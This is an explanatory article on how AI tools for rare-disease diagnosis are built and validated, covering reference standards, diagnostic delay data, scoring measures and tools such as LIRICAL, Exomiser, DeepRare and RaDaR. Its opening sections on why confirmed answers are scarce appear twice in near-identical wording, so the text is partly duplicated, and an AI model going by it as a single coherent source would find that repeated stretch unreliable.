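# Validating AI judgments when confirmed answers are rare and slow to arrive

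## Why confirmed answers are scarce and late in rare disease

Validating an AI system means comparing its judgments with answers that people have established by some other route, which is hard to do in rare-disease diagnosis. By the usual European threshold, a disease is rare when fewer than 1 person in 2,000 has it. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of rare diseases at more than 7,000, about 80% of them genetic. It also cites an estimate from the International Rare Diseases Research Consortium that 260 to 280 new genetic ones are discovered each year. Hospitals have begun to use AI to find and diagnose these patients, but it is hard to measure how often such a system is right, because most of the diseases have hardly any test cases and many patients' true diagnoses are unknown.

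Kyra, whose case appears in OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026), went through nearly two decades of tests and consultations before she got a diagnosis. She was 9 when her mother noticed in karate class that she no longer got as low in her stances. Her paediatrician could not explain the muscle weakness and sent her to a specialist. By 13 she was in a wheelchair and depended on a ventilator. Then researchers at Boston Children's Hospital ran her data, with those of 375 other unsolved cases, through an OpenAI reasoning model, and follow-up work traced her weakness to a variant in the HSPB8 gene. She has a form of myofibrillar myopathy, in which abnormal proteins build up in the muscle fibres. A genetic counsellor rang her about a week before her 28th birthday. In ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of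 uncertainty* (2026), she said she hadn't expected to get an answer in her lifetime.

### Where an AI judgment could have come in

Kyra's case involved AI only at the end. If her doctors had used it from the start, it could have made four very different judgments, and the wait to check each one would have ranged from a day to most of her life.

At Kyra's first specialist visit, a system could have read the notes and listed her features. Clinicians call this phenotyping, which means recording a patient's observable features in a structured form that allows comparison across patients. Many tools take their terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard hierarchy of abnormal features in which "near sighted" in a doctor's note becomes the term Myopia, with its own code number. In *An artificial intelligence framework for end-to-end rare disease phenotyping from clinical notes*, Shyr,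 Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a phenotyping system on 16,357 notes from 143 patients, comparing its output with the HPO terms that clinicians had chosen for the same people. The comparison didn't require diagnoses, and the patients came from a network that admits people because earlier investigation has failed to produce one. A doctor with Kyra's file could have checked a list of her features in the same way when she was 9.

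A system can use the features to produce a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of diseases that could explain them. Zhao and colleagues built DeepRare to produce such lists. An evaluator needs to know which disease the patient has to check one. A list from Kyra's first year of illness might have had the right disease at the top, but nobody could have confirmed that for about 18 years.

Genetic data allow a narrower judgment about which variant causes the illness. Exome sequencing, which reads the protein-coding parts of a person's genes, finds thousands of variants, nearly all of them irrelevant. The Boston team gave the model each patient's HPO terms and a filtered table of variants, and asked for the most plausible explanation. A laboratory can establish fairly quickly that a patient carries a given variant, but experts decide whether it causes the disease by weighing evidence under a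 shared classification scheme.

Flagging a child to see a geneticist is the crudest judgment an AI can make here, but it might have helped Kyra most. ThinkRare, an algorithm at the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario, scans health records and flags children for further testing without predicting which disease they have. *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases* (Spichak, 2026) reports 21 new diagnoses from it so far and a success rate of 70%. Those figures come from children the hospital followed up. Finding out how many the algorithm missed, among the several hundred thousand children who visited the clinics, would require testing children it never flagged.

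All four judgments need a reference standard, a procedure whose result the evaluator treats as the right answer. For Shyr and colleagues, it was the clinicians' choice of terms. The Boston team was stricter and counted a finding as a diagnosis only after experts had reviewed the evidence and classified the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, a certified laboratory had confirmed it, and the clinical team had returned the result to the family. A confirmed case is one for which the reference standard has given a result, but that result can still be wrong. Catherine Brownstein, one of the study's lead researchers, told Spichak that in an early trial on 20 solved cases, the model's one apparent mistake was the clinicians', who had missed a second diagnosis.

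### Few answers, late answers and no answers

The lack of data on rare diseases is three separate problems: each disease has few cases, some answers take years to arrive, and others never arrive. These problems need different remedies because each leaves the evaluator ignorant of something different.

Confirmed answers are scarce partly because rare diseases have few cases. ABC News, citing a patients' charity, put the number of published cases of Kyra's disease at 60. Even if every one of those patients had been diagnosed within a week, there would still be only 60. Zhao and colleagues assembled one of the largest test collections in the field, with some 6,500 cases, but it covers 3,134 diseases, or about two cases each. DeepRare's overall score on such a collection measures how it does across the mix of diseases, but a doctor can learn very little from it about any single disease. The team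 looked separately at diseases with ten cases or fewer and found that DeepRare's first suggestion was right more than 80% of the time for 31.8% of them. But when a disease has five cases or fewer, a system can exceed 80% only by getting every case right. With a single case it scores either 0% or 100%, so some diseases will have been counted as successes because of one lucky guess.

A late answer may be accurate, but it applies to a judgment made years earlier, probably by a version of the system that the hospital has since replaced. How well the current version does on current patients remains unknown. The answers that come early are also not a representative sample. de Oliveira, Broch and colleagues (2026), in *Rare diseases in Brazil*, report a median wait of about nine months for achondroplasia, a visible disorder of bone growth, and of 13.5 years for hereditary angioedema, whose intermittent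 swelling doctors easily mistake for an allergy. An evaluator who stopped collecting answers two years after the first symptoms would have them for more than half of the achondroplasia cases and fewer than a quarter of the angioedema cases. If the diseases that doctors recognise quickly are also easier for the AI, as I expect they often are, the AI's score will be too high.

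## Why confirmed answers are scarce and late in rare disease

Validating an AI system means comparing its judgments with answers that people have established by some other route. This is hard in rare-disease diagnosis because most of the diseases have hardly any test cases, and many patients have a disease that nobody has identified. Hospitals have begun to use AI to find and diagnose these patients. In Europe, a disease usually counts as rare when fewer than 1 person in 2,000 has it. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of rare diseases at more than 7,000, about 80% of them genetic, and cites an estimate from the International Rare Diseases Research Consortium that 260 to 280 new genetic ones are discovered each year.

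A patient with a rare disease can go through nearly two decades of tests and consultations before getting a diagnosis. Kyra, whose case appears in OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026), was 9 when her mother noticed in karate class that she no longer got as low in her stances. Her paediatrician could not explain the muscle weakness and sent her to a specialist. By 13 she was in a wheelchair and depended on a ventilator. Researchers at Boston Children's Hospital eventually ran her data and those of 375 other unsolved cases through an OpenAI reasoning model, and follow-up work traced her weakness to a variant in the HSPB8 gene. She has a form of myofibrillar myopathy, in which abnormal proteins build up in the muscle fibres. A genetic counsellor rang her about a week before her 28th birthday. "I just didn't expect to get an answer in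 my lifetime," she said in ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026).

### Where an AI judgment could have come in

AI played a part in Kyra's case only at the end. If her doctors had used it from the start, it could have made four different judgments, and the wait to check each one would have ranged from a day to most of her life.

At the first specialist visit, a system could have read the notes and listed Kyra's features. Clinicians call this phenotyping, which means recording a patient's observable features in a structured form that allows comparison across patients. Many tools take their terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard hierarchy of abnormal features, in which "near sighted" in a doctor's note becomes the term Myopia with its own code number. Shyr, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *An artificial intelligence framework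 for end-to-end rare disease phenotyping from clinical notes*, tested such a system on 16,357 notes from 143 patients, comparing its output with the HPO terms that clinicians had chosen for the same patients. The comparison required no diagnoses, and the patients came from a network that admits people because earlier investigation has failed to produce one. A doctor with Kyra's file could have checked such a list when she was 9.

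A system can use the features to produce a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of diseases that could explain them. Zhao and colleagues built DeepRare to do this. To check a list, an evaluator needs to know which disease the patient has. Even if a list from Kyra's first year of illness had ranked the right disease first, nobody could have confirmed that for about 18 years.

With genetic data, the judgment narrows to which variant causes the illness. Exome sequencing, which reads the protein-coding parts of a person's genes, finds thousands of variants, nearly all of them irrelevant. The Boston team gave the model each patient's HPO terms and a filtered table of variants, and asked for the most plausible explanation. A laboratory can establish fairly quickly that a patient carries a given variant, but to decide whether it causes the disease, experts have to weigh evidence under a shared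 classification scheme.

The crudest judgment, that a child should see a geneticist, might have helped Kyra most. ThinkRare, an algorithm at the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario, scans health records and flags children for further testing without predicting which disease they have. *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases* (Spichak, 2026) reports that it has led to 21 new diagnoses so far, with a success rate of 70%. Those figures come from children the hospital followed up. Finding out how many ThinkRare missed, among the several hundred thousand children seen at the clinics, would require testing children it never flagged.

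All four judgments need a reference standard, a procedure whose result the evaluator treats as the right answer. For Shyr and colleagues, it was the clinicians' own choice of terms. The Boston team's standard was stricter. They counted a finding as a diagnosis only after experts had reviewed the evidence and classified the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, a certified laboratory had confirmed it, and the clinical team had returned the result to the family. A confirmed case is one for which the reference standard has given a result, but that result can still be wrong. Catherine Brownstein, one of the study's lead researchers, told Spichak that in an early trial on 20 solved cases, the model's one apparent mistake was the clinicians', who had missed a second diagnosis.

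### Few answers, late answers and no answers

"Lack of data" in rare disease covers three separate problems: each disease has few cases, some answers take years to arrive, and others never arrive. Each problem keeps the evaluator from knowing something different, so each needs a different remedy.

Confirmed answers are scarce partly because there are few cases. ABC News, citing a patients' charity, reported 60 published cases of Kyra's disease. Even if all those patients had been diagnosed within a week, there would still be only 60. Zhao and colleagues assembled a test collection of about 6,500 cases, which is very large for the field, but it covers 3,134 diseases, or about two cases each. DeepRare's overall score on such a collection measures its performance across the mix of diseases, but gives a doctor very little information about any one of them. The team also looked separately at diseases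 with ten cases or fewer, and found that DeepRare's first suggestion was right more than 80% of the time for 31.8% of them. But with five cases or fewer, a system can only exceed 80% by getting every case right, and with a single case it scores either 0% or 100%, so some diseases may well have passed the threshold because of one lucky answer.

A late answer, even if correct, grades a judgment made years earlier, probably by a version of the system that the hospital has since replaced. How well the current version does on current patients remains unknown. The answers that come early are also an unrepresentative sample. de Oliveira, Broch and colleagues (2026), in *Rare diseases in Brazil*, report a median wait for a diagnosis of about nine months for achondroplasia, a visible disorder of bone growth, and of 13.5 years for hereditary angioedema, whose intermittent symptoms doctors easily mistake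 for an allergy. An evaluator who counted only diagnoses made within two years of the first symptoms would include more than half of the achondroplasia cases but fewer than a quarter of the angioedema cases. If the diseases that doctors recognise quickly are also easier for the AI, which seems likely, its score will be too high.

Roughly half of people with rare diseases remain undiagnosed after extensive testing and specialist review, according to OpenAI, and in the Boston study 358 of the 376 cases were still unsolved at the end. If a suggestion from the model led nowhere in one of those unsolved cases, it may have been wrong, or right but not yet provable. The evaluator therefore cannot know how often the model is wrong, or how many diagnoses it overlooked, among the patients hospitals most want it to help.

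A late answer looks the same as a missing one until it arrives. Brownstein told ABC News that a genetic test that is negative now may not stay negative, because researchers keep linking new genes to disease. Other answers are already known but missing from the file. Other clinicians had already established 7 of the 18 Boston diagnoses, but the results had not reached the record that the team reviewed.

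### How long the wait is

The broadest European figures come from Rare Barometer, the survey programme of the patient federation EURORDIS. *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays* (Faye, Crocione and colleagues, 2024) analysed replies from 6,507 people in 41 countries and found a mean of 4.7 years from first symptoms to confirmed diagnosis. Half of the respondents were diagnosed within about nine months, but a quarter waited more than five years and pulled the average up. The familiar "five-year odyssey" is a mean of this kind, so it misdescribes the typical patient. On average, patients saw a doctor about five months after their first symptoms, and the remaining 4.3 years passed inside the health system.

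Other averages differ a good deal. Shyr and colleagues give the usual range as four to eight years, and de Oliveira and colleagues list national means from 4.3 years in China to 7.6 in the United States. Benito-Lozano, López-Villalba and colleagues used a Spanish patient registry (*Diagnostic delay in rare diseases*, 2022). *Diagnostic delay in rare diseases in the Campania region* covers part of southern Italy. Chen, Zhou and colleagues reconstructed the histories of 113 patients at two Chinese hospitals (*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, 2026).

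| Source | Patients | Mean wait (years) | Median (years) | How the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faye and colleagues | 6,507, Europe | 4.7 | 0.8 | Dates as patients or relatives reported them |
| de Oliveira and colleagues | 5,984, Brazil | 6.2 | 2.9 | Leaves out prenatal and newborn-screening diagnoses |
| Benito-Lozano and colleagues | 3,304, Spain | 6.2 | 2 | Enters diagnoses before symptoms as zero years |
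| *Diagnostic delay in rare diseases in the Campania region* | 7,909, Italy | 3.4 | – | From first symptoms to diagnosis |
| Chen and colleagues | 113, China | 3.8 | – | Stops at the first documented suspicion |

Some of this spread is real, but a lot of it comes from how the interval is measured. Every zero in the Spanish data lowers the mean, and measuring only until a disease is suspected shortens the interval. The mix of diseases also matters. When de Oliveira and colleagues removed hereditary angioedema from the figures for Brazil's Southeast, the region's mean fell from 7.8 years to 7.1. *Patient- and Caregiver-Reported Experiences of Rare Diseases in Türkiye* treats the interval as only a secondary statistic because people misremember when symptoms began and the different routes to a diagnosis are not comparable.

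The larger problem is that all five averages leave out people who are still waiting. In the European survey, people diagnosed before 2000 had waited 2.5 years on average, while those diagnosed between 2015 and 2019 had waited 5.5. Faye and colleagues point out that new tests can raise the average by ending some very long searches, because those patients then enter the figures for the first time. They suspect a similar effect explains the short waits in eastern, central and southern Europe, where patients may get a diagnosis quickly or not at all.

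The Spanish registry gives the opposite false impression, making the fall in diagnostic delay look larger than it is. Among patients whose symptoms began before 1980, 74% waited more than a year for a diagnosis, compared with 40% of those whose symptoms began in 2010 or later. Benito-Lozano and colleagues interpret this as a fall in delay, steepest after 2018. Part of the fall must be an artifact of the cutoff, because their data end on 1 January 2022 and include only people with a diagnosis. Patients whose symptoms began during 2021 could therefore appear only if they were diagnosed within a year.

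De Oliveira and colleagues found that including undiagnosed patients raised the estimated median age at diagnosis in Brazil. Among the 8,476 people with a diagnosis, the median age at which they received it was 8.7 years. The team then added 6,575 undiagnosed people using a Kaplan–Meier analysis, which keeps people without an outcome in the calculation and treats them as still waiting. The estimated median rose to 23.6 years. Even that figure assumes that the people still waiting, some of whom will never get an answer, will be diagnosed at the same rate as others of their age.

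### The basic measures

Suppose a hospital runs a flagging tool on 1,000 children, 10 of whom have a rare disease. The tool flags 8 of those 10 and 99 of the other 990. Its sensitivity, the share of affected children it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of unaffected children it doesn't flag, is 90%. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged children who are affected, is 8 out of 107, or about 7.5%. Positive predictive value depends heavily on how rare the disease is. With the same sensitivity and specificity but only 1 affected child in 2,000, about 1 flag in 250 would be correct. Positive predictive value is also the easiest of the three to obtain, because it requires answers only for the flagged children.

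Researchers mostly score ranked lists by Recall@k, the share of cases in which the right diagnosis is among the first k suggestions. They can compute it only for patients with a confirmed diagnosis. DeepRare's average Recall@1 was 57% and its Recall@3 was 65%, so the right disease was second or third on the list in another 8% of cases. Chen and colleagues used Recall@5 as their main measure because they judged that a doctor can reasonably review five candidates.

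A system's confidence is well calibrated when it matches how often the system is right. For example, about 80 of every 100 diagnoses given at 80% confidence are correct. The Boston model's confidence scores averaged 85.6 on solved cases that it consistently got right and 42.1 on solved cases where it was wrong or gave no answer. That gap makes the scores useful for deciding which cases to review first. However, OpenAI states that the scores were not calibrated probabilities, so a score of 85 does not mean that the diagnosis has an 85% chance of being right.

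Diagnostic yield is the share of all examined cases that end in a confirmed diagnosis, which is different from accuracy. The Boston yield was 18 out of 376, or 4.8%, and it ranged from 1% in sudden unexplained deaths of children to 13% in a group of 15 young people with early psychosis. Yields varied partly because some groups were more likely than others to have a single-gene cause. Of 57 neuromuscular cases that doctors had already solved, the workflow got 45, or 79%, right in both of two runs. On 61 unsolved neuromuscular cases, including Kyra's, the yield was 6.6%.

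## How phenotyping and diagnosis tools reach a judgment

A diagnosis tool usually reaches its ranked list in several steps, and a mistake in an early step affects everything after it. Someone who sees only the final list can count the wrong answers, but can't tell whether the tool missed a symptom in the notes, gave it too little weight or had poor information about the disease. When few cases have been confirmed, knowing how the tool works helps a great deal because it suggests which patients the tool is likely to misdiagnose.

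### From notes to a list of features

RARE-PHENIX, Shyr and colleagues' phenotyping system, first uses a large language model to mark each phrase in a patient's notes that describes a possible sign of rare disease. The team trained models for this step on 832 expert-annotated documents about rare diseases and on synthetic notes that GPT-4 wrote based on real patients' HPO terms.

The system then matches each marked phrase to an HPO term. It retrieves the ten terms closest in meaning, and a language model picks one or answers "none". This keeps the model from inventing terms, but the model cannot choose the right term if it is not among the ten.

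Finally, a ranking model puts the most useful terms first. Fatigue, for instance, fits so many diseases that it hardly narrows the search. The model considers how many known diseases and genes are linked to each term, along with the patient's age, sex and main type of symptom. Shyr and colleagues trained it to rank the terms that clinicians had chosen for a patient above decoys, including close neighbours in the hierarchy. It therefore learned which features clinicians tend to select. Those probably overlap heavily with the features that lead to a diagnosis, but the study did not test whether better lists produce better diagnoses.

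The 2,671 training patients came from 11 sites of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network in the United States. The 143 test patients, with their 16,357 notes, came from a twelfth site, Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The team removed any note written after the network's own evaluation began, since it might have contained the clinicians' conclusions. They scored how closely the system's terms resembled the clinicians' list, giving partial credit for related terms. With 50 terms per patient, RARE-PHENIX scored about 0.70 out of 1, compared with about 0.58 for PhenoBERT, an earlier deep-learning system. PhenoBERT's terms went through the same ranking model, so the difference comes from extraction and matching.

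Matching improved the precision of the lists the most. With the best-performing language model, 25% of the extracted phrases agreed with the clinicians' list before matching, and 43% did afterwards. The share of the clinicians' terms that the system found rose only from 70% to 71%.

Clinicians also reviewed 271 terms that the system had missed. They attributed only 3% to true extraction errors, in which the system overlooked a feature stated clearly in the notes. Most of the others were features expressed indirectly in the notes, such as "both feet appear to be small" for the HPO term Short foot. In some cases the system had chosen a related or broader term, and some findings from physical examinations were not in the notes.

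Those absent findings mean that no system reading the notes could fully reproduce the clinicians' lists. A system is also marked wrong for listing a symptom the patient did have, such as nausea, if the clinicians left it out as uninformative. Since the Vanderbilt clinicians chose a median of 17 terms per patient, at least 33 terms in a typical list of 50 had to count as wrong. The median was 7 terms per patient at the Utah site and 22 at the University of California, Los Angeles. The patients may have differed, but some of that gap probably reflects local habits in how much clinicians record. Shyr and colleagues acknowledge that the lists may be incomplete and vary between clinicians, so the score measures agreement with a particular group of doctors and may understate how much the system gets right.

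The 3% figure makes the system look better than it is, though. A phenotyping tool is meant to recognise small feet as Short foot, and when it fails to, a doctor who relies on its list misses the feature whether or not the reviewers call it an extraction error. The training data may partly explain such misses, because GPT-4 had put each HPO term into the synthetic notes word for word, which gave the models little practice with the indirect language of real notes.

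### Ranking diseases by likelihood ratio

A tool that receives a list of HPO terms needs a rule for how strongly each one counts for or against a disease. *Interpretable Clinical Genomics with a Likelihood Ratio Paradigm* (Robinson, Ravanmehr and colleagues, 2020) introduced LIRICAL, which treats every feature as a diagnostic test. The likelihood ratio of a feature is its frequency among people with the disease divided by its frequency among people without the disease. If 50% of patients with a disease have a feature and 1% of other patients do, the ratio is 50.

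LIRICAL takes the frequencies from the HPO project's database, which records, for example, that 19 of 437 people with neurofibromatosis type 1 had seizures. For people without the disease, it uses the average frequency across all the other diseases in the database. This assumes that anyone whose genome is under investigation has some genetic disease.

Suppose that a patient has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a certain disease before anyone considers the features. This is close to LIRICAL's own starting point. Beckwith, Danis and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging clinical intuition to improve accuracy of phenotype-driven prioritization*, put it at 1 in 8,297, because the tool treats all 8,297 diseases in the database as equally likely. The patient has three features, with likelihood ratios of 50, 20 and 10. LIRICAL multiplies them:

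50 × 20 × 10 = 10,000

The odds of the disease were 1 to 9,999. Multiplied by 10,000, they become 10,000 to 9,999, which is a probability of about 50%.

The multiplication is valid only if the features are independent, as Robinson and colleagues state. Having one feature must not change the chance of having another, either among people with the disease or among people without it. Suppose instead that everyone who has the feature with a ratio of 50 also has the one with a ratio of 20, whatever their disease. The second feature adds no information, so the correct combined ratio is 50 × 10 = 500, and the probability is about 5%. LIRICAL would still report 50%. If a doctor then entered a fourth term that only restated the feature with a ratio of 20, LIRICAL would multiply by 20 again and report 95%.

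Such overlaps are easy to find. In a sample result from LIRICAL's documentation, rod-cone dystrophy has a ratio of about 45 and macular degeneration a ratio of about 33. Both describe degeneration of the retina, so they probably occur together far more often than by chance, but LIRICAL multiplies the two ratios to get almost 1,500. *CAVaLRi* extends the method by learning from data how much weight to give the phenotype, the genotype and the inheritance pattern. The learned weights could reduce the effect of inflated phenotype ratios on average, but they would not identify the patients whose features overlap.

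If the database does not link a feature to the disease, LIRICAL gives the feature a fixed ratio of 1/100, which would cut the 50% in the worked case to 1%. *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases* reports that patients often have many such features. If the database lists a feature without a frequency, LIRICAL assumes that every patient with the disease has it. The ratio will then be five times too high for a feature that only a fifth of them have.

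A fixed ratio can decide a case by itself. When the patient's record and the database both rule out the same feature, LIRICAL multiplies the odds by 1,000. In one example from Robinson and colleagues, including an absent feature raised the probability of the right diagnosis from 1.2% to 92.4%, which matches a factor of 1,000. Recording what a patient does not have is clearly valuable, but LIRICAL's documentation describes the size of this factor as arbitrary.

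The order of the list seems to stay mostly accurate even with a fair amount of error in the database. *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* (2025) asked six language models for the main features of 10,892 diseases. The models reproduced few of the features that experts had recorded, but LIRICAL ranked diseases for 8,000 patient records almost as well with the models' profiles as with the experts'. Errors probably affect the probabilities more than the order, because an error that raises every disease's ratio by the same factor makes all the probabilities too high without changing the order.

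Giving every disease the same starting probability is another simplification. A clinic for skeletal disorders sees far more skeletal disease than a general clinic does, so Beckwith and colleagues built an extension that lets a doctor raise the starting probability for a group of diseases. One of their examples uses a sixfold increase, which in the worked case would raise a 50% probability to about 86% with no change in the patient's features. If the doctor picks the wrong group, the right diagnosis can fall down the list.

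LIRICAL's percentages do not add up to 100, because it compares each disease separately with all the others combined. Robinson and colleagues describe a simulated patient with a variant in the gene FBN1. The tool gave 100% to Marfan syndrome and 99% to Marfan lipodystrophy syndrome, which are competing explanations of the same variant. A high percentage is a good reason to look at a candidate, and the team suggests using the percentages to choose which unsolved cases to reanalyse. Checking whether they are well calibrated requires confirmed cases.

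### Combining features with genetic variants

A patient's symptoms alone often fit several diseases. *An Improved Phenotype-Driven Tool for Rare Mendelian Variant Prioritization* (Cipriani, Pontikos and colleagues, 2020) describes and tests Exomiser, which combines a patient's HPO terms with a file of the patient's genetic variants. Exomiser first filters out variants that are too common, of an unsuitable type or inconsistent with the expected inheritance pattern.

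Exomiser gives each remaining variant a score between 0 and 1 by multiplying its rarity score by its predicted harm score. The rarity score is 1 for a variant absent from population databases and 0 for one with a frequency above 2%. The predicted harm score is the highest score from the prediction programs the user selected. A single program that wrongly rates a harmless variant as damaging can therefore move that variant up the list.

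Exomiser also scores each gene by how well the patient's features match what researchers know about it. It compares the patient's features with those of human diseases linked to the gene, of mice and zebrafish in which the gene is altered, and of genes whose proteins interact with the gene's own. It keeps the best match and combines this phenotype score with the variant score. The comparisons with animals and interacting genes allow it to suggest a gene that has no known human disease yet.

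To see how much the features contribute, Cipriani and colleagues ran Exomiser on 134 patients with inherited retinal disease whose causal variants were already known. It ranked the right variants first in 74% of patients with the HPO terms and 3% without them. However, the terms were unusually good. Three eye specialists had drawn up a fixed list of one to six terms for each clinical diagnosis, so every patient with the same diagnosis had the same terms. In effect, Exomiser was given a specialist's judgment of the type of disease. The test also left out 12 patients whose diagnoses involved gains or losses of longer stretches of DNA, which this version of Exomiser could not analyse. Counting them as failures would lower the 74% to about 68%.

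Filtering can also remove the right answer. In a recessive disease, both copies of a gene carry a harmful variant, but sequencing sometimes detects only one. Robinson and colleagues simulated this by deleting one of the two variants in 221 recessive cases. The share in which Exomiser ranked the right gene first fell from 71.0% to 20.1%. For LIRICAL, which lowers such a gene's score without excluding it, the share fell from 84.6% to 62.0%. An ordinary test on solved cases would probably miss this weakness, because doctors are more likely to solve a recessive case when sequencing has found both variants.

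### An agent that searches and reviews its own answer

In DeepRare, Zhao and colleagues replaced a single formula with a language model that directs a set of other programs. The coordinating model, DeepSeek-V3 by default, keeps a running memory of what the programs find. For a new patient, DeepRare works roughly as follows:

1. It extracts features from the notes and converts them to HPO terms.
2. It searches the web, medical literature and rare-disease databases for those terms, and looks for similar patients in a bank of 67,795 past cases.
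3. It runs two existing diagnosis tools, PhenoBrain and PubCaseFinder, on the terms. If there is a file of genetic variants, it also runs Exomiser.
4. The coordinating model proposes a list of diseases, looks up each one and decides whether it still fits the patient. If it rejects them all, it searches more widely and starts again.
5. It returns a ranked list, with reasons and links to references.

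DeepRare can lose information when it converts extracted features to HPO terms, because it discards any feature whose similarity to the nearest term is below 0.8. The coordinating model still has the original notes when it makes its final judgment, but the case search and the diagnosis tools never receive the discarded feature. DeepRare applies the same cut-off when it matches its proposed diseases to standard names, so it could drop a correct diagnosis because it is worded unusually.

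Across five public datasets, DeepSeek-V3 on its own ranked the right disease first in 27% of cases on average. DeepRare, with its extra machinery, did so in 57%. Three specialists classified 200 cases in which the right disease was missing from DeepRare's top five. In 41%, the reasoning was coherent but gave features the wrong weight, for example by stressing a common antibody result over a much more informative low enzyme level. In another 38.5%, DeepRare had chosen a disease that looks almost the same as the right one. Factual errors in the reasoning accounted for only 2.5%.

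These failures need different remedies. Self-review may not correct a badly weighted feature, because the same model proposes the list and reviews it. When diseases look alike, genetic data can supply the information missing from the symptoms. Among 168 patients at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai, adding their genetic variants raised the share whose correct disease was ranked first from 39.9% to 69.1%.

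Ten physicians checked the references in 180 cases and rejected fewer than 5% on average. Some of the rejected references were web addresses the model had made up, and others supported a wrong diagnosis.

An agent's performance also depends on parts that a hospital may not be able to reproduce. Zhao and colleagues found that changing the coordinating model made little difference, but all five models they tried were large commercial or open ones. In *HPOQuest*, Zaripova, Navab and colleagues (2026) ran DeepRare with a smaller model, Qwen-32B, and without its private bank of similar cases. On a set of 40 cases, this version put the right disease first in 17.5%, compared with 78% in the original study. It is unclear how much of the drop came from the model and how much from the missing case bank. On a set of 624 cases, the smaller model did better than GPT-4o, scoring 45.0% against 36.9%.

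Incomplete input lowered the results everywhere. When Zaripova and colleagues gave the smaller version only three HPO terms per patient, its score fell from 17.5% to 5.0% on the 40 cases and from 45.0% to 33.2% on the 624. For patients with more than three recorded terms, two of the three terms given were the rarest on the patient's list, so a doctor at a first appointment might have less information than the tool did. A tool that does well on complete records may therefore do much worse early in an illness, when an answer would save the most time.

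### A model trained on real and synthetic patients

Chen and colleagues built RaDaR, a language model that suggests diagnoses directly from the notes and is small enough for hospitals to run on their own computers. They trained an existing open model on 49,170 real cases from published reports and 104,666 synthetic ones. Published reports are spread very unevenly across diseases. The real cases covered only 3.5% of diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million, and adding the synthetic cases raised this to about 33%.

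To create a synthetic patient, the team took up to three of a disease's common features from Orphanet, a rare-disease database, and added others at random, weighted by how often they occur. They then made the list messier by replacing some features with vaguer terms, mixing in features of similar diseases and, if the list was long, sometimes leaving some out. GPT-4o wrote a case history from the list without seeing the disease's name, so that it would not produce a textbook description. The team then gave it the name, and it corrected anything implausible.

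The team trained RaDaR in two stages. First, RaDaR learned to imitate reasoning that DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, had written for each case. When DeepSeek-R1 got a diagnosis wrong, the team gave it the answer and had it reason again. Then RaDaR attempted a selection of cases several times, and the team trained it to prefer reasoning that led to the right disease over reasoning that did not.

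In an experiment with a smaller model, training on synthetic patient cases alone gave an accuracy of 39.1%, slightly higher than the 37.6% from real cases alone. Adding synthetic cases to real ones helped most for diseases with no real training cases, where accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points. But the method depends on what Orphanet records about a disease, and nearly 2,000 rare diseases remain outside the training set because nobody has catalogued their features. RaDaR was also trained partly on explanations that DeepSeek-R1 wrote after being given the answer, so a persuasive explanation from RaDaR is weak evidence that its diagnosis is right.

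### What is lost when notes become HPO terms

RaDaR can work from either full notes or HPO terms, so Chen and colleagues could measure how much worse it performs with only the terms. At Peking Union Medical College Hospital, its Recall@5 fell from 66.92% with full notes to 35.07% with HPO terms alone. Recall@5 also fell sharply at two other Chinese hospitals. The team ran DeepRare on the same patients for comparison.

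| Hospital | Patients | RaDaR, full notes | RaDaR, HPO terms only | DeepRare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peking Union | 211 | 66.9% | 35.1% | 32.2% |
| Xuanwu | 35 | 72.6% | 28.6% | 37.1% |
| Xijing | 27 | 84.1% | 55.6% | 63.0% |

RaDaR loses its lead over DeepRare at Xuanwu and Xijing when RaDaR has only HPO terms, although DeepRare then leads by only three patients at Xuanwu and two at Xijing. Most of RaDaR's lead therefore seems to come from the notes. DeepRare was also at a disadvantage because the team had to run it without PubCaseFinder and with only part of its case bank.

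A list of terms can leave out the order in which symptoms appeared and the circumstances around them. When Chen and colleagues looked at individual cases, they found that some of the gap came from these omissions and some from mistakes in extracting the terms. Better extraction could fix only the mistakes. The comparison probably exaggerates both effects, because RaDaR was trained on written case histories rather than bare lists of terms. The notes may also have contained doctors' hints about the diagnosis. The team cut each record just before the first explicit mention of the diagnosis, but a doctor may order a test for a suspected disease before naming it.

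Chen and colleagues warn against judging HPO-based methods by this result alone. On RareBench, a public set of cases recorded as HPO terms, LIRICAL ranked the right disease first more often than any other system they tested, including all the language models. They recommend using a model like RaDaR, which reads the notes, alongside tools that work from HPO terms.

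## Choosing test cases and deciding what counts as right

To test a diagnosis tool, an evaluator needs a set of patients, an accepted answer for each one, and a rule for deciding whether the tool's answer matches it. Each of these choices can change the score a great deal, even if the tool stays the same.

### Where the accepted answer comes from

Genetic confirmation is the strictest reference standard in common use. Most laboratories classify variants under criteria that two professional bodies, the Association for Molecular Pathology and the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, issued jointly in 2015. An assessor gathers evidence of different strengths, such as how rare the variant is, whether the patient's parents lack it, and whether it damages the protein in laboratory experiments. The assessor then applies rules for combining the evidence to place the variant in one of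 five classes, from benign to pathogenic. "Likely pathogenic" means a certainty above 90%, so even a careful laboratory will get some of these wrong. Laboratories revise their classifications as evidence accumulates.

The criteria also allow evidence that a diagnosis tool may already have used. A close match between a patient's features and a disease with a single genetic cause counts in favour of a variant in the relevant gene, as do computer predictions that the variant is harmful. Exomiser uses both kinds of information, so genetic confirmation is less independent of Exomiser than it looks.

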